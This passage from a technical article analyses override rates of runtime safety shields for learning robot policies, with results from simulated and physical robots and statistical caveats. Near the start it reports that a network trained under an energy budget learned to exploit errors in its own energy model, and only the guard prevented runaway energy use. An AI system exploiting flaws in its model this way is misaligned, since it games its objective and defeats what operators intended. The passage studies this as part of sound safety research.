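If the policy exceeds its correction budget, $\lambda$ rises and further corrections are penalized more heavily. For convex problems, Wang shows that the final value satisfies $\partial L^*/\partial B=-\lambda^*$, so $\lambda^*$ is the task performance lost for each unit by which the budget shrinks. A value near zero means that the policy could manage with fewer corrections without performing worse, while a large value means that keeping corrections low is reducing task performance. Neural networks aren't convex, so $\lambda$ is only a rough guide for them.

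Wang also switched the guard off and left the projection on. The energy use of the network trained with a budget rose from 586 kWh to 2.6 million kWh, because the network had learned to exploit errors in its own energy model and only the guard had been preventing the consequences. $V_{\text{pre}}$ can miss a related problem because it scores proposals only in states that the protected system visits. A policy may make reasonable proposals in those states yet fail in the ones it would reach on its own.

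### Reference policies and swaps

To find out whether the tasks have become easier, engineers can keep a frozen copy of the original policy and run it through the same shield on the new tasks. In the hospital example, suppose that the robot made 12 deliveries an hour before training and hit a foam dummy in 20 of 100 doorway tests with the shield off. These invented results would distinguish the three explanations for the drop from 10% to 2%:

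| Explanation | Frozen copy's override rate on the new tasks | New policy's deliveries per hour | Dummies hit in the original tests, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer policy | 10% | 12 | 3 |
| Timid policy | 10% | 7 | 3 |
| Easier tasks | 2% | 14 | 20 |

Removing the shield doesn't show whether a policy is safer or just timid, since either kind rarely hits the dummy. A timid policy makes fewer deliveries, so the return should be reported with the override rate. The frozen copy can also help expose over-blocking, because it still proposes the short routes that the new policy has given up, and its log shows whether the shield still blocks them. Someone must still check whether those blocks are needed.

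Testing each policy with each shield separates their effects more fully. With two policies and two shields, running all four pairs on the same tasks shows whether a good result comes from the policy, the shield or the combination. One of the two shield conditions can be no shield.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, ran most of such a comparison in simulation. Two four-legged robots played games in which a robot had to reach a line on the far side of a field, and falling, leaving the field or causing a collision meant an immediate loss. One policy trained with a shield and kept it. Four others trained with different methods for discouraging violations, and played both without a shield and with the same shield added afterwards. In the version with one attacker and one defender, the results were:

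| Training method | Games won, shield off → on | Games without a violation, shield off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
| Shield during training | not tested → 77.5% | not tested → 87.9% |

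The shield used with the best policy made three of the other four policies win less often. The policy whose training episodes ended at a violation won 22 percentage points less often with the shield and was no safer. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots attack, adding the shield changed win rates by at most 7.4 points, so how much the shield lowers win rates also depends on the task.

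Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the shield often propose unsafe actions, which the shield overrides, while the policy trained with it learned to work within its limits. This is plausible, but they give no override rates to confirm it. They also didn't test the shield-trained policy with the shield off, so how much it depends on the shield is unknown.

They then had a physical Unitree Go2 play against a person, with ten trials in each role. The shield-trained policy, with its shield on, scored in seven trials as attacker and held the person off in seven as defender. It avoided violations in eight trials as attacker and nine as defender. The best of the other policies scored in five and held the person off in six. Those policies ran without a shield, so the hardware trials can't separate the benefit of training with the shield from the benefit of having it on.

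The defender trained with a limit on expected violations had none in ten trials, but it moved passively across the field and never stopped the attacker. A shield would probably have had little to correct.

The human opponent's behaviour also changed with the robot's skill. The opponent reached an average peak speed of 2.14 m/s against the shield-trained attacker, but only 0.74 m/s against one that scored in two of its ten trials. A better policy can therefore make its own tasks harder, and its override rate might rise for that reason alone. A frozen reference policy doesn't fully solve this problem when people share the robot's space, because they may react differently to that policy too.

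## Do intervention rates measured in simulation hold on hardware?

Robots are slow to test and easy to break, so the largest samples of shield behaviour come from simulators. Checking whether those results hold on hardware requires measuring the same shield in the same way in both settings. Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid. One shield's override rate doubled on the real robot, and its collision rate also rose.

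### One humanoid, three sets of numbers

The robot had to walk to a goal past one or more blue bins. A simple controller steered it towards the goal and ignored obstacles, so any avoidance had to come from the shield. A learned network scored each walking command for safety. If the score fell below a threshold, a second learned network supplied the command instead. The safety rule was to stay at least 1 m from the nearest obstacle.

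The three main versions of the shield took input from a camera, a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) or both. Li measured each version in simulation, then on the robot with the same networks, and then on the robot after tuning. The tuning used 157 trajectories recorded while a person drove the robot by remote control. The hardware tests used the same ten layouts of start, goal and bin for every shield.

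| Shield | Setting | Steps overridden | Success | Collision | Average speed | Closest distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simulation | – | 55% | 49% | 0.40 m/s | 0.54 m |
| None | Robot | – | 0% | 100% | not given | 0 m |
| Camera | Simulation | 23.2% | 72% | 30% | 0.39 m/s | 0.69 m |
| Camera | Robot, before tuning | 48.7% | 20% | 80% | 0.21 m/s | 0.41 m |
| Camera | Robot, after tuning | 42.5% | 40% | 50% | 0.23 m/s | 0.49 m |
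| LiDAR | Simulation | 37.3% | 79% | 20% | 0.39 m/s | 0.78 m |
| LiDAR | Robot, before tuning | 45.3% | 50% | 30% | 0.22 m/s | 0.53 m |
| LiDAR | Robot, after tuning | 39.1% | 70% | 10% | 0.24 m/s | 0.62 m |
| Both | Simulation | 28.9% | 79% | 18% | 0.42 m/s | 0.84 m |
| Both | Robot, before tuning | 38.2% | 60% | 20% | 0.24 m/s | 0.59 m |
| Both | Robot, after tuning | 31.5% | 80% | 10% | 0.26 m/s | 0.68 m |

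The camera shield overrode the fewest steps of the three shields in simulation but the most on the robot, so the simulated rates would have misled an engineer choosing the least intrusive shield. The camera shield also protected the robot least, with eight collisions in ten trials before tuning and five after.

These conditions favoured transfer, because Li reconstructed the simulated scene from videos of the real laboratory and put blue bins in it. But real camera images still differ from rendered ones, and the shields with LiDAR, which measures geometry directly, changed much less.

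Frequent overrides and frequent collisions could mean that the camera shield overrode at the wrong moments, or that it reacted in time but steered badly, since a separate network produces the backup command. Logging whether an override was active when the robot hit the bin would help distinguish these cases. The tuning retrained both networks, so the published rates don't show which of them improved.

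Li also tested each shield with a world model. The camera shield with a world model had the lowest override rate of the six shields in simulation, at 18.5%. On the robot before tuning, it overrode 46.8% of steps, and the robot collided in eight of ten trials.

### A bin in the way every time

The simulated and physical trials differed in layout as well as in the robot. In simulation, 10% of the trials had no bin, 45% had one and 45% had two, and the start and goal were random points in a 7 by 6 m area. Without a shield, the robot succeeded in 55% of these trials. In the hardware trials, a bin always stood in front of the robot, close to its path, and the unshielded robot hit it all ten times.

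A difference in the share of trials that would end in a crash without the shield can by itself nearly double the override rate. Suppose a shield overrides 45% of steps in those trials and 5% in the rest. Its override rate is 25% if half the trials would end in a crash without it, and 45% if all of them would.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* contains a milder example, entirely in simulation. The filter used the either-terminal rule, a 10 mm margin and a retreat as the backup action. It rejected 1.7% of steps on the main test bench, where the unfiltered policy caused a hazard in 26.9% of episodes. With the same settings and randomly placed battery modules, it rejected 1.0% of steps, and the unfiltered policy caused a hazard in 11.5% of episodes.

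The success rates need a similar adjustment. If $s_{\text{off}}$ and $s_{\text{on}}$ are the success rates without and with the shield, the net share of failing trials that the shield rescues is

$$\frac{s_{\text{on}}-s_{\text{off}}}{1-s_{\text{off}}}.$$

| Shield | Simulation | Robot, before tuning | Robot, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 38% | 20% | 40% |
| LiDAR | 53% | 50% | 70% |
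| Both | 53% | 60% | 80% |

By this measure, the camera shield's success rate fell from 38% in simulation to 20% on the robot, rather than from 72% to 20%, and the two shields with LiDAR did about as well on the robot as in simulation. The adjustment is rough because half of the simulated trials had two bins, and those trials may be harder to rescue, but it suggests that harder trials caused much of the apparent loss.

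Route length also affects the intervention rate. A robot within 1 m of an obstacle has broken Li's rule, so an exact version of the shield with a threshold of zero would override every step there. In the one hardware example that Li plots, the goal was 2 m ahead. If a bin stood halfway along a straight route of that length, the whole route would be within 1 m of it. Two random points in the simulated area are 3.4 m apart on average, and only 59% of a straight route that long would be within 1 m of a bin at its midpoint.

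The learned shields were less strict than this rule. In every row of the first table, the average closest distance is under 1 m. Many of the overrides were probably needed under the rule but not to prevent a collision, since the robot was walking slowly and the bin has a radius of only about 25 cm. The override rate counts these together with the overrides that were needed to prevent a collision.

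Two other columns are hard to compare. On hardware, the robot walked at little more than half its simulated speed, but Li gives no hardware speed for the unshielded robot, so we can't tell whether the shield slowed it down. The closest distance is supposed to be measured from the robot's base to the centre of the obstacle, yet the table gives zero for the unshielded hardware trials. A robot that hits the side of a bin doesn't reach the bin's centre, so that row must follow some other convention.

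Hazard-free control trials would have helped interpret both the speed and the overrides. Li's simulation included trials without a bin, and the plotted paths look similar with and without a shield. But similar paths can include brief overrides, and Li gives no separate override rate for these trials. There are no reported hardware trials without a bin, so the share of needless overrides on the real robot is unknown.

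### Neither a success nor a collision

Subtracting successes and collisions from the ten hardware trials gives the number that ended in neither:

| Shield | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0 | 1 |
| LiDAR | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Camera, with world model | 0 | 1 |
| LiDAR, with world model | 3 | 2 |
| Both, with world model | 2 | 1 |

These counts are upper limits on the number of stalls. Before tuning, the camera shield had the highest override rate of the six but no unfinished trials, because every failure was a collision with the bin. Its overrides therefore didn't lead to stalls. By contrast, on the electrical-switching humanoid described earlier, holds appeared only on hardware.

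Across all six shields, tuning reduced collisions from 25 to 13 in 60 trials and raised successes from 26 to 39. The number of unfinished trials hardly changed, from 9 to 8.

The same subtraction doesn't work for the simulated trials, because the success and collision rates add up to 104% without a shield and 102% with the camera shield. Li defines success as reaching the goal without a collision, so the two rates should add up to at most 100%, and rounding can explain only one percentage point of the excess. We therefore can't tell from the simulated figures whether unfinished trials were more common on the robot than in simulation.

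### Wrong measurements and normal-looking rates

A shield may become less safe on hardware even if its intervention rate stays the same. The battery-recycling tests show how this can happen, because they gave the filter wrong distances but scored hazards by the true ones. The experimenters drew a random error for each episode and kept it fixed throughout, as a badly calibrated camera might do. The error sizes in the table are standard deviations.

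A "terminal error" shifts the distance to each of the two battery terminals independently. A "payload error" shifts both distances by the same amount, as if the filter had the wrong size for the object in the gripper. These are the results for the either-terminal rule with a 10 mm margin, from 192 episodes per row:

| Error | Steps rejected | Episodes with a hazard | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
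| None | 1.7% | 1.6% | 44.3% |
| Terminals, 5 mm | 1.7% | 3.6% | 45.8% |
| Terminals, 10 mm | 1.8% | 7.3% | 42.7% |
| Terminals, 20 mm | 2.7% | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| Payload, 10 mm | 1.5% | 12.0% | 41.1% |

With a 10 mm terminal error, the hazard rate more than quadrupled while the intervention rate barely changed. With a 10 mm payload error, the intervention rate fell and the hazard rate rose to more than seven times its original value. A team that saw only the intervention rate might conclude that the filter had become less intrusive. The payload error had a similar effect on the rule that combines a both-terminals check with a smaller margin around each terminal, lowering its intervention rate from 1.8% to 1.6% and raising its hazard rate from 2.1% to 8.9%.

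The payload error is more harmful because it shifts both distances in the same direction, so neither can compensate for the other. If the filter underestimates the object's size, both terminals seem farther away than they are. In about 16% of episodes, the error exceeds one standard deviation in that direction. The filter then still measures 10 mm of clearance when the object is already touching a terminal, so a 10 mm margin gives no protection. By contrast, independent terminal errors can make one terminal seem too far away and the other too close, and the rule reacts to whichever seems closer. This probably also explains why the 20 mm terminal error increased both interventions and hazards.

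On the G1, the camera shield has more overrides and more collisions, as in the 20 mm row. This similarity doesn't establish the cause, but the payload row shows that fewer overrides would have been no more reassuring. A physical test therefore needs an independent measurement of the hazard, such as motion capture or a force sensor. If the test uses the shield's own distance estimate to identify hazards, an error in that estimate will distort both the override rate and the hazard count.

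### When a person also intervenes

Some shields try to correct for such errors while the robot runs. Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, built one for robots that learn by trial and error on hardware. It starts from an approximate model of the robot, estimates how much the model's local errors matter for safety, and becomes more conservative to allow for them. A shield like this can therefore override more often on hardware than in simulation and still be working as intended.

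Lu and colleagues tested it on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot. Their abstract describes the result as safe learning "with minimal human intervention", but gives no count of human interventions or shield overrides. A shield could override every second action without anyone having to touch the robot, so little human intervention doesn't imply a low override rate.

The two counts can also affect each other. If an overcautious shield holds a learning robot in a corner until somebody carries it back to the start, the log may record one human intervention and no collision. Someone looking only at the human count would blame the policy, although the shield caused the intervention. Logging the reason for each human intervention (danger, a stall or a routine reset) would avoid this mistake.

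*UniIntervene++* shows how much an intervention rate can depend on whether it counts only human interventions or automatic ones too, although its automatic helpers assist with the task rather than enforce a safety rule. While a real robot arm learned five tasks, a person controlled 0.77% of the training steps on average. Including the automatic helpers, interventions covered 56.04% of the steps. With an older method that relied on a person for all corrections, the human share was 54.03%. The policy therefore received about as much help as with the older method, but almost all of it came from software.

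*BEE* (2026), another study of learning on real robots, also defines intervention rate as the share of control steps a person took over during training, so the figure can't be compared with a shield's override rate.

### How much ten trials can show

After tuning, the G1 shield with both sensors succeeded in eight of ten trials, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for its true success rate. If the true rate were at the lower end, the chance of eight or more successes would be only 2.5%, as would the chance of eight or fewer at the upper end. The camera shield succeeded in four of ten trials, which gives an interval of 12% to 74%.

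Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed if both shields had the same true rate. For 8 successes against 4, that is 17% of the time, so these trials alone don't establish that the second sensor helped after tuning. Before tuning, the camera shield had 8 collisions and the combined shield had 2. Chance would produce a gap at least that large only 2.3% of the time, which is much stronger evidence of a difference.

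The benefit of tuning is less certain than the averages suggest. The camera shield's successes rose from two to four on the same ten layouts. A paired test counts only the layouts where the outcome changed. Even if only two changed, both for the better, two changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time. All six shields improved, and their total collisions fell from 25 in 60 trials to 13 in 60, which would give a p-value of about 0.03 if all the trials were independent. But the shields faced the same ten layouts, and tuning used the same recordings for all of them. If one layout happened to be set up slightly more easily the second time, it could change the results for all six shields.

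False alarms need even larger samples because a good shield seldom raises them. Suppose that a shield raises none in 20 hazard-free control trials. If its true rate per trial is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%,$$

so the shield could still raise a false alarm in about one trial in seven. Bringing the limit below 5% takes 59 control trials without a false alarm, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

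In the *WAtcher* controls, which had 60 layouts per method, Safe-Guard raised 3 false alarms and the depth check raised 9. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.13, so the difference could be due to chance. If both methods faced the same 60 layouts, a paired test could give a p-value anywhere from 0.03 to 0.15, depending on how many false alarms they shared, which is a good reason to publish results for each layout. If the true rates are 5% and 15%, an experimenter would need roughly 140 to 160 control trials per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

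This problem seems not to affect override rates, because every trial contains many control steps. If each of Li's hardware runs lasted about 8 seconds at 15 steps per second, ten runs would contain about 1,200 steps. If those steps were independent, the combined shield's override rate of 31.5% would have an uncertainty range of 29% to 34%.

That interval is much too narrow. If the shield overrides one step, it will probably override the next one too, because the robot is still beside the same bin. The override rate also varied widely between runs, and the published spread is 20.5 percentage points. If that spread is a standard deviation over the ten runs, the interval is 17% to 46%. For the camera shield before tuning, the same calculation gives 25% to 72%, which barely excludes its simulated rate of 23.2%. The camera shield's drop from 48.7% to 42.5% after tuning is small compared with this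 uncertainty.

A standard formula converts correlated steps into an equivalent number of independent ones. For $N$ runs of $m$ steps each,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar steps within one run are, from 0 for no more similar than steps from different runs to 1 for identical. The combined shield's figures imply that $\rho$ is about 0.19, so its 1,200 steps carry as much information about the average rate as 51 independent ones. Logging the same runs at 50 Hz would produce 4,000 steps, worth about 52. A faster log can show short overrides more precisely, but only more runs, preferably in new layouts, can narrow the interval much.

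The same caution applies to safety violations in simulation. *SHIELD* (2025), which describes a safety filter later used on a G1, reports the share of steps that broke the safety rule across 100 simulated trials of 2,000 steps each. Even if no step broke the rule, the 100 trials would be compatible with a violation in up to 3% of future trials.
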